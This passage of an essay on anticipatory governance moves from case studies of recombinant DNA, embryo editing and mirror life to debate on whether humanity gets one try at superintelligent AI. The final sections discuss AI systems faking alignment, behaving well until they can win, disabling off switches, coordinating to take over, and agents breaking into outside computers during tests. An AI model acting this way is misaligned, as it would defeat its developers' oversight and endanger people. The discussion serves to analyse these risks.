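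In a later paper, Nordmann extends the criticism to anticipatory governance. He argues that people living with a new technology will have different values from ours, so it is paternalistic to judge their world by our own. He also thinks that focusing on the future can make us miss the present. In his account, fracking surprised policymakers because they expected the latest scientific breakthroughs to determine where energy would come from and overlooked an old idea.

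Defenders of anticipatory governance say this criticism is mostly of prediction, which they also reject. If a group discusses several conflicting futures, its members are less likely to treat any one as inevitable. Guston added that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Nordmann is happy for people to imagine other worlds and decide whether they would like to live in them, as long as nobody presents those worlds as forecasts.

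The forum's briefing blurred that line. It called its scenes fictional but said that scientists had checked their technical plausibility, and it described them in the present tense, like product announcements. Participants could reasonably have concluded that brain chips were close. But most of their recommendations, such as better regulation and priority for treating disease, would make sense even if no such chip ever appeared. Nordmann's objection is much more serious when a scenario is used to justify a large expense or a ban that would be pointless if the scenario were wrong.

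### Did any decision change?

The citizens' forum had no formal link to anyone with the power to act on its advice. *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* reports that Guston arranged a briefing for the congressional nanotechnology caucus in March 2009, and that participants in Colorado wrote an open letter asking their representatives to listen. There is no sign that either changed a law or a research budget. Participants finished more confident in their ability to discuss technology and less convinced that politicians cared what people like them thought, and both views may well have been correct.

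Smaller decisions did change. The diagnostics laboratory changed its research focus, and some laboratories that hosted social scientists changed their practices. Guston also credits a graduate course with helping Phoenix's planning department develop scenarios and consult neighbourhoods for its long-term plan. In each case, the decision-makers took part in the exercise, which probably matters more than whether it was large or representative.

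SPICE is the most visible case. The review delayed its balloon test and made some of the wider questions public. But the project had other problems, so nobody can say whether the team would have cancelled the test without the review.

The evidence is thin partly because the people who ran these exercises also wrote most of the reports on them. In a better study, researchers would randomly choose which of several willing laboratories received a visitor, and a year later outsiders would compare the laboratories' experiments without knowing which had been visited. Even with twenty laboratories, the study could detect only a large effect. Finding out whether anticipatory governance had prevented a serious accident would be harder still, because such accidents are rare with or without it.

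Guston's later *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) concedes that giving previously excluded people a voice may not be a complete solution, but holds that it can help steer technology toward more humane ends. That is believable, but it is a much weaker claim than saying deliberation can replace a trial run, since people in a workshop can only discuss the faults that somebody thinks of.

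### From nanotechnology to AI

Governments have since adopted much of the vocabulary. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence (which includes foresight), public and stakeholder engagement, agile regulation, and international cooperation. The framework gives less prominence than the Arizona programme does to social scientists in laboratories, and much more to what governments can do.

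Agile regulation includes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A sandbox is a trial run, and it can reveal faults that nobody in a scenario workshop imagined. It also has the usual limits of a small trial. A bank that tests a lending program on a thousand customers won't learn what happens when every bank uses the same program.

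Ojanen and colleagues used a different tool, the Delphi study, to examine European AI governance in a paper published in December 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see the group's answers and arguments, and then answer again. Their version, a policy Delphi, is meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. Over two rounds in 2024, policymakers, researchers and people from non-governmental organisations largely agreed that the future of AI regulation would depend more on implementing and enforcing the law than on its technical details.

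The experts also thought that some of the most desirable policies, such as more citizen participation, were among the less likely to happen. This fits with the 2008 forum, which had difficulty getting anyone to use its advice. But a Delphi study records what a particular group of experts believes. If they all overlook the same danger, a second round may only make them more confident.

Capability-based planning is meant to depend less on accurate forecasts. Defence planners turned to it after the Cold War, when they could no longer say which enemy they would face, and in August 2026 researchers proposed using it for AI crises. Planners imagine many different crises without ranking them by likelihood, work out what people would need to be able to do in each, and build the abilities useful in many of them.

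Suppose a government lists twelve possible AI crises. Being able to reach every major developer at any hour might help in ten of them, being able to run hospitals without their usual software in six, and a defence against one particular kind of cyberattack in only one. With a limited budget, the government would start by making sure it could reach the developers. Nordmann would probably agree with much of this, since he praises firefighters and pilots who train for surprises without claiming to know the future.

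Still, planners can't entirely avoid ranking the crises. Counting each crisis once treats all twelve as equally important, and splitting cyberattacks into five crises makes defences against them look like a much better purchase. An ability that helps in only one crisis may also be the best one to buy if that crisis could kill millions of people. Planners therefore have to make a rough judgement about severity and likelihood, and it is better to state it openly than to leave it implicit in the list.

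Most of the abilities in such a plan are forms of Wildavsky's resilience, so they would be useless after an error that left nobody able to correct it. To prevent such an error, a government would need to be able to notice the danger and stop the developer, and it would have to decide in advance what evidence would justify stopping the developer.

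## Has deliberation ever stopped or reshaped a technology in advance?

Biologists have tried at least three times to agree on limits before the accident they feared could happen: on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, inherited changes to human embryos since 2015, and mirror life since 2024. People usually cite recombinant DNA as the success, and it is the only case old enough to judge by its results.

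### A pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. They can put a frog gene into a bacterium, for example, and the bacterium will copy it every time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object that if the new DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories, it might give people cancer. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he held off.

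By 1973 other researchers had moved genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice. He and ten colleagues responded with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

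Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium. Both helped organise what followed, so they are not neutral, but nobody seems to have found a violation.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They had hardly any data on harm. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year, explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) that they would have to do the experiments that looked dangerous to find out whether they were.

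The Asilomar participants dealt with this by matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk and planning to revise the estimates. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
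| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could create a severe disease or ecological hazard | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

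The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous for any of these laboratories, so they deferred work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, and with batches of more than ten litres that might make harmful products.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, also promoted the idea of making the bacteria themselves a barrier by crippling them so that they would die if they escaped. Under the later NIH rules, one grade of crippled *E. coli* had to be so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size. About 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill, which is a good reason to treat large batches separately.

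In the final vote, only four or five people raised their hands against the provisional statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, thought that most participants knew too little about dangerous germs, but he voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues.

### How the rules changed

The NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. It paid for most of the research, so it could punish laboratories that broke them by withdrawing their money. Congress considered 16 bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, which left private companies free to ignore the guidelines. Many followed them anyway, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees with the NIH by 1983, as Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA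 Research* (1983).

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, added its own check by asking Harvard and MIT to suspend the two most tightly contained kinds of recombinant DNA work for six months while a board of residents reviewed it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. The 2008 citizens' forum on human enhancement had far less influence because it wasn't advising on a pending decision.

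Meanwhile, researchers were testing whether the fears were justified. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. In 1979 an NIH team reported a more direct test, the kind of experiment that scientists had asked their colleagues to put off in the 1974 letter. The team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice in a high-containment laboratory. The mice did not become infected.

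The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research at the end of 1978 and then revised them about every three months. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools were teaching them. They knew of no documented harm to public health from the experiments.

In this case, deliberation gave researchers time to build safer laboratories and weaker bacteria before they tried the technology in stages. It did not replace trial and error. The participants predicted the hazards poorly, mostly overestimating them, but they were much better at setting up a way to find out how large the hazards were and at writing rules that people could loosen when the results came in.

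The caution hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to take its work to a military-grade laboratory in England because the rules for human DNA were so strict. Its rivals at Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and succeeded first. According to Distillations, Berg told a television interviewer in 1977 that he didn't know whether he would speak up if he had to do it again.

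### Who and what Asilomar left out

Most participants were molecular biologists who wanted to do the research. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that such scientists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later argued that the organisers could have asked for nominations from specialists in infectious disease, or invited environmental and occupational health groups. He conceded that they might then have lost control of the issues.

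The organisers also kept ethical questions off the agenda, including the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were speculative. The organisers left out biological weapons because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them, but the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its bioweapons programme.

Leaving out so many questions probably made agreement possible. In four days, a hundred and fifty people could settle which laboratory suited which experiment, but they couldn't have settled whether parents may genetically modify their children. As a result, there was no agreed answer to that question when such modification became practical.

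For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, more than 300 people returned to Asilomar with a much wider agenda. They produced no joint statement. Over the next three months they drafted 27 "entreaties" on subjects such as engineered organisms in the open environment, biological weapons and AI, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). One track brought in Indigenous participants, who wrote *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025).

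An entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of those present, so it reflects the concern of a group and not necessarily a consensus of the meeting. The subject had also become harder since 1975. The organisms were supposed to stay in the laboratory then, but farmers now spread engineered bacteria over millions of acres to supply crops with nitrogen, and containment levels don't help with organisms that people release on purpose.

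### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. The gene-cutting tool CRISPR made this feasible, and in April 2015 a Chinese team reported trying CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The edit worked in only a few embryos, and the tool also cut the DNA in the wrong places.

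That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the organising committee. The committee supported laboratory research but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad societal consensus on the proposed use. It did not say how much consensus would be enough or who would declare that it existed.

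In November 2018, just before the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to prevent a father from infecting his children. By He's own data, the edits didn't match the natural mutation known to protect people. He had kept the project secret from most of his field, though a few foreign scientists knew of his plans.

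The reaction was quick and almost entirely hostile. Eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in 2019 for a fixed-length moratorium, after which each country could decide for itself. In December of that year, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. A third child had been born by then. Later research supported the caution. In 2020, a team at Columbia University found that cutting a chromosome in human embryos often caused them to lose part or all of it. The third summit, in 2023, again found heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

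The law is much firmer now than in 2015. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. Britain prohibits it, and since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application for a trial, a rule it must renew every year. In a 2020 survey of 106 countries, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly allowed them.

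Commercial interest has grown all the same. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they were working towards embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would do only laboratory research until it could show the method was safe. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

The 2015 statement did not stop He Jiankui, but it made clear that he had broken a rule, and nobody is known to have followed his example. It could not offer a safer way to experiment, as Asilomar did, because heritable editing has no equivalent of a weakened bacterium. Researchers can learn from animals and from embryos in a dish, but the next step is to create a child, who can't consent to the trial and will live with any mistake. The mistake would spread slowly, though, because only the child's descendants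 can inherit it.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which are useful for research and perhaps as drugs, because mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body, according to BBC Science Focus. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

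In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They noted that living things recognise and attack one another largely by molecular shape. Human immune cells detect bacteria by molecules that fit their receptors, and they cut up bacterial proteins with enzymes that don't work on mirror proteins. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not use a mirror bacterium's machinery to reproduce, and most antibiotics would not fit their targets. A mirror bacterium could not live on most ordinary sugars, but it could use nutrients that have no handedness, and a photosynthetic version would need only light, carbon dioxide and minerals. If all this is right, such an organism might spread through soil, water and bodies with little to stop it. Stanford University (2024) summarises the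 feared result as untreatable infections and irreversible disruption of ecosystems.

A 1992 letter in *Science* had already warned that mirror life would have a built-in immunity to attack from ordinary life, as Smith (2025) notes in *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies. A thorough analysis, 300 pages long, followed 32 years later. Until then, most of the few scientists who had considered mirror life thought it would hardly interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Several of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

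They thought the ability to build mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Estimates like this can go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that this ability was growing and that laboratories had already made several of the basic parts.

Critics have challenged different parts of the argument. The immunologist Perrin told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the analysis said too little about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many existing drugs might work. These are good questions, and researchers can study some of them safely, for instance by testing how immune cells react to mirror molecules that can't reproduce. But answering them fully would require creating a living mirror bacterium, which might be impossible to undo.

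The essay *Mirror Life* relays another objection, made by Alexander Titus, who writes on biotechnology policy. He argues that people demanded bans on recombinant DNA and modified crops for fear of disasters that never came, while the benefits did. That is a fair reason to distrust alarm in general, but it is weaker here because recombinant DNA had enormous expected benefits and mirror bacteria have almost none. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. If an experiment offers very little, even a small chance of catastrophe is enough to rule it out.

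Deciding where research should stop is difficult because the same tools may lead to both mirror molecules and self-replicating mirror life. United Nations University considers the risk from the molecules low and the risk from mirror life extremely high. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would let chemists make mirror drugs more easily, but it would also be a central part of a mirror cell. *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (WHO, 2026) lists mirror genomes among the possible precursors to mirror life. Slides on the National Academies website include suggestions to prevent mirror genomes and monitor who buys pieces of mirror DNA.

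Official bodies have so far mostly given advice. One of the 2025 Asilomar entreaties was not to create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports these responses and quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 80 percent of those polled at a workshop in Washington in October 2025 thought governments should already be considering regulation, and 6 percent disagreed. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most biologists.

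### What made restraint easier

| | Recombinant DNA | Edited embryos | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deliberated | Mostly molecular biologists | National academies, with scientists, ethicists and lawyers | Biologists, later UN bodies |
| Evidence | Almost none on harm | Experiments on animals and embryos | Theory and work on mirror molecules |
| Decision | A seven-month pause, then containment in stages | No pregnancies until editing is safe and widely accepted | Advice not to build mirror bacteria |
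| Who complied | Apparently everyone during the pause | Nearly everyone, but not He | No known violation, but nobody can build one yet |
| What people learned later | The hazards were much smaller than feared | Editing can damage embryos in further ways | Too early to say |

Restraint was easier where few people could do the work. In 1974 most of the laboratories able to join DNA belonged to one community and relied on a few public funders. The field of mirror biology is even smaller. Embryo editing needs only a competent fertility clinic and a cheap tool, so one determined man and a few colleagues could break the rule.

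Having alternatives to the restricted work also helped. Researchers who agreed to use weakened bacteria could continue most of their experiments. Mirror biologists can keep making mirror molecules, or build artificial cells of the ordinary handedness. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened, so few medical needs can be met only by editing embryos.

The effect of distance from profit is harder to judge. None of the people who signed the 1974 letter had a product to sell, unlike the AI companies that have paused work on their models. But Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, one of the signatories, co-founded Genentech in 1976. So commercial hopes did not prevent a short pause, though they might well have prevented a long one. No one has pointed to a commercial use for mirror bacteria,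 but start-ups are already raising money for embryo editing.

Three cases are weak evidence, especially since people remember these three because somebody deliberated. A fair test would start from a list of technologies that looked dangerous early on, including those where the warning failed or nobody gave one. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together, so we can't tell from these cases which of them mattered. Even the best case, Asilomar, doesn't show that deliberation prevented a disaster, because the bacteria were harmless and there would probably have been no epidemic without the meeting.

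Mirror life could become a better test. So far most biologists have given up nothing under the agreement, since they had no plans to build a mirror cell and couldn't have built one anyway, but they will have to give something up when a drug company wants a mirror ribosome.

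## Does humanity get only one try at superintelligent AI?

AI companies would lose a great deal by agreeing not to build more capable systems, unlike biologists, who lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. Anyone who asks the companies to hold back therefore needs a strong reason. One proposed reason is that humanity will get only one try at superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking.

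Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for years that humanity gets only one try at superintelligent AI. In a June 2022 list of dangers, which MIRI later republished in revised form, he wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The first critical try is the first time an AI system is able to disempower humanity. He said developers can learn plenty from weaker systems before that point, but after it "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors."

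In 2002, Bostrom had said much the same about existential risks in general. Yudkowsky added that difficult engineering projects tend to fail the first time people depend on them. He explained why in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which he posted on 4 May 2026. The essay's main examples are two spacecraft and a line of forts.

### Two lost spacecraft

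NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Nobody could go and replace it, but engineers had designed the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from running down too far. The update overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to correct the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

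Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. The link let engineers correct many errors, but the lander was still out of reach, and they could not fix an error in the link itself. An AI developer's equivalent might be an off switch, or the ability to retrain a system that misbehaves. Neither would help if the fault led the AI to disable these safeguards or persuade its operators not to use them.

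Mars Observer cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked slowly past valves during the flight, mixed in the pipes and exploded during preparations for arrival. No test on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leaks in weightlessness, even though NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber. Investigators also criticised NASA for relying on designs that had worked in Earth orbit but didn't suit such a long voyage.

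These examples make engineers look slightly worse than they were. Viking 1 landed successfully on the first try, and NASA had designed it to work on the surface for only 90 days, so the fatal update came at the end of a very successful mission. NASA also recovered from the loss of Mars Observer, because the explosion had destroyed only a spacecraft, and it sent copies of several of the instruments to Mars in 1996. Yudkowsky accepts that Mars Observer was a single try only for the people who had staked part of their careers on it, and he thinks that with superintelligent AI everyone would be in their position.

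### One project with many parts

Yudkowsky argues that a project can have only one try even if people can retry most of its parts. The founders of a new shoe company can throw away a bad shoe and design another, but they usually can't start the company again once they have spent the money and their investors have lost patience. This is his answer to AI developers who might say they get thousands of tries, since they train many systems, watch them fail and train better ones.

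His example of the forts is the Maginot Line, which France built along its borders using lessons from the First World War. French generals expected an invading army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, long enough for them to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond, and France fell. Although French soldiers could lose a skirmish and fight again the next day, the generals could not go back to 1929 and build different forts.

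In the same campaign, Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked, as a reader pointed out beneath the essay. The argument leaves out that having one try doesn't make failure likely, a point the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made in 2024. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water gets only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but poisoning is unlikely.

Another comment on the essay distinguishes "first" from "critical". A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable. How much it counts as a first try depends on how much it differs, in ways that matter, from everything before it. When astronauts fly in a capsule identical to ten that have already returned safely, the flight is critical for them but hardly a first try. The first launch into orbit was much more of a first try, because nobody had flown a rocket under those conditions.

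Humanity might get only one try at superintelligent AI, because a failed attempt could produce a hostile AI that stops people from building a better one. Some other deadly problems allow several tries. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth and the first rocket misses, people can launch another as long as there is time.

### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied to the 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers have to succeed at the critical moment, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can build small systems that go wrong in instructive ways and check how well their tools reveal what happens inside a system.

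Christiano also rejected the idea of a single large jump. Developers keep training AI systems as the systems gradually become more capable, so good behaviour doesn't have to carry over all at once from a very weak system to a very strong one.

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky asks whether people can learn enough beforehand, and says he never claimed that they can learn nothing. Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the knowledge from earlier probes, but it still failed. He also thinks weaker AI systems differ from stronger ones in the most important way. Lending somebody ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten and wait. Similarly, a weak AI system that wanted to take over might realize that it would lose, and so behave well.

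Gradual progress doesn't fully remove this difference, because at some point developers go from a system that would probably lose to one that would probably win. But it helps, because the chance of winning would also rise gradually. A system with a one in five chance of winning might try, especially if it expected its developers to replace it soon. It would probably fail, and people who saw the attempt could learn from it.

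Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect surprises in his 2022 list. An AI system might pretend to be aligned to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the typical problem of superintelligence, about half of the problems will first appear after it, when the AI may already be hiding them. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, they can then see and study the later problems, and if they don't, they will be in trouble whatever the other problems are. This is a good reply if a solution that works on weak systems also works on strong ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

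Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if they foresaw the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that also worked on the real system. Suppose there are ten fatal problems, and developers have a 90 percent chance of doing all of this for each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of solving all ten is only about 35 percent. With a 99 percent chance for each problem, it rises to about 90 percent. A fairly small disagreement about how well laboratory solutions carry over can therefore lead to a large disagreement about how likely humanity is to survive.

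Nobody knows the real numbers. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the 2022 list, commented on the new essay that preparation with weaker systems can substantially change the chance of catastrophe. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much, and he didn't think the essay helped to settle that question.

Examples from spaceflight don't settle the question either. Experience carried over well enough for the first Moon landing, as Carlsmith notes, but not for Mars Observer. A former aerospace engineer commented that roughly half of the early CubeSats, small satellites often built by universities, never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about a fifth, partly because builders could buy parts that had already flown. So experience helps a great deal, but a one in five chance of failure would be far too high if everyone's life depended on the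 attempt.

AI developers are in a more worrying position than NASA was, because they understand their systems less well. NASA's engineers could write down the laws that governed every part of Mars Observer, but nobody can do this for the reasoning inside a large AI system. Yudkowsky thinks wise engineers recognise when a project is beyond them. An aerospace engineer would refuse to design a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, however careful her procedures were, because nobody knows what such a virus should look like. He thinks AI companies should, for the same reason, refuse to build superintelligence with present methods.

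Christiano is less pessimistic about the science, but he concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not find out that they have failed until it is too late. He thought people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

Some people think reasoning could replace much of the trial and error. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that trying things out is useful only because it reveals how part of the world works, and that anyone who already knows how that part works can skip the trying. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first square without playing a game. A critic replied that nobody can play pinball expertly on a worn table after seeing only a photograph of it, because the ball's path depends on small irregularities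 that somebody has to find by playing or measuring. A trained AI system seems much more like the worn table. If the essay is right, an AI might also do something dangerous without practising first, so people would get no warning from clumsy early attempts.

### Whether the critical try has to come

Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve a single AI system powerful enough to defeat humanity. In 2024, Carlsmith asked whether any single system has to become that powerful, and worked through several ways AI systems could gain such power. He counted copies of a system that share its goals as part of the same AI.

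| Who could disempower humanity | What would lead to disaster | Can people avoid giving AI this power? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | It tries to take over | Plausibly, and they should try |
| A group of AIs that can coordinate | They agree to take over together | Harder |
| Many AIs acting separately over a short time | They seek power at about the same time | Harder still |
| Many AIs acting separately over a long time | They seek power one after another, and people fail to correct them | Easier than over a short time |

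To prevent any single AI from being able to take over, people would need to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. They could spread power among many systems and institutions and keep improving their defences. But these defences may depend on AI. For example, a company might need one superintelligent system to protect its computers from another. If all the AIs protecting people could agree to turn against them, people would have replaced the first kind of critical try, in which one AI could take over, with the second, in which many AIs could take over together.

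Carlsmith suggests making it harder for AIs to coordinate, and relying more on tools that have no goals of their own and whose behaviour people can verify. He expects both to become difficult once AI systems are much more capable than the people watching them. Yudkowsky dismisses plans in which AIs police one another, because he thinks superintelligent systems would negotiate a deal that excluded people. He also says that if such a plan failed, nobody would get to try another. The same is true of any last line of defence, which is a reason to have several safeguards.

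AIs that never communicate could still overwhelm people if enough of them went wrong before anyone could correct them. Suppose there are ten systems, each with a 1 percent chance of going wrong in any month, and people can handle two failures at once but not three. If people repair every failure by the end of the month, the chance of disaster is about 0.14 percent a year. If they wait until the end of the year, it is nearly 10 percent. Quick repair therefore greatly reduces the risk, at least while the failures are independent. They might not be, because a war could give many AIs an opportunity at the same time, or one AI's visible attempt could encourage the others.

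Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any one AI from ever having the power to take over. He thinks it will be hard to prevent AIs from having that power collectively if development continues and superhuman systems spread through the economy. But AIs could have the power without using it, and he leaves open how hard it will be to build AIs that don't want to use it.

This is why he thinks the central question is how much people can learn when less is at stake. People have sometimes got complicated things right the first time, usually because they practised under conditions similar enough to the real ones. The fear about AI is that such practice won't teach people much, perhaps because an AI would deliberately behave well during it. If that fear is wrong, a first critical try could pass without anyone noticing.

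Success at the first critical try wouldn't necessarily end the danger, because developers might then build something stronger and take a similar risk again.

### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI has used the fear of getting only one try as an argument for releasing AI early. In a February 2023 statement, the company said it wanted to deploy less powerful systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, because things often turn out more strangely in practice than in theory. It said this gradual approach, which it calls iterative deployment, would also give the public and governments time to understand AI, adjust to it and regulate it while the stakes were fairly low.

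OpenAI had once been more hesitant. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because people might misuse it. In March 2025 it said it had previously expected human-level AI to arrive at a single moment, which would make it sensible to practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expected a continuous series of systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

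Iterative deployment works well for faults that ordinary users bring out. Millions of people will find ways to misuse a chatbot that a few hundred testers would miss, and the company can then block those misuses. It is much less clear that iterative deployment helps with the first critical try, because it only works if progress is gradual, failures are visible and there is time to respond.

Christiano's arguments partly support the assumption of gradual progress. He expects AI to improve its own design gradually, but he thinks it may take only a few years, and possibly only months, for AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. The public also learns nothing from releases about systems that a company keeps to itself. If the company's strongest AI is helping to design the next one internally, the public may be learning about a system several steps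 behind.

Some serious failures are visible, such as when AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests in 2026. Marks had pointed out in his earlier criticism that AI systems might start to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers several chances to catch them and try again. But developers would learn least about the systems that deceived them successfully. Without other evidence, a year with no known deception could mean that the AI was honest or that it had become better at lying.

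Time to respond is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. A company that stops to fix a problem may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A system may also be hard to withdraw once businesses depend on it, as Collingridge warned about technology in general. In several war games run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the players' AI systems warned that they couldn't reliably align their successors and asked for a slower pace. The players acting as chief executives overruled them, according to a comment beneath Yudkowsky's essay. This is weak evidence, since players in a game may be more reckless than real executives, but real companies do face pressure not to slow down.

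OpenAI acknowledged some of this in 2023, when it said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment, such as accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. For the critical try, OpenAI would have to make that judgement before the failure. Iterative deployment can help developers prepare for that try by letting them see similar systems in use, but it can't give them another try if that one fails.

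### Should people prevent small failures?

Preventing small failures might be a mistake if people learn from them. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures might make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

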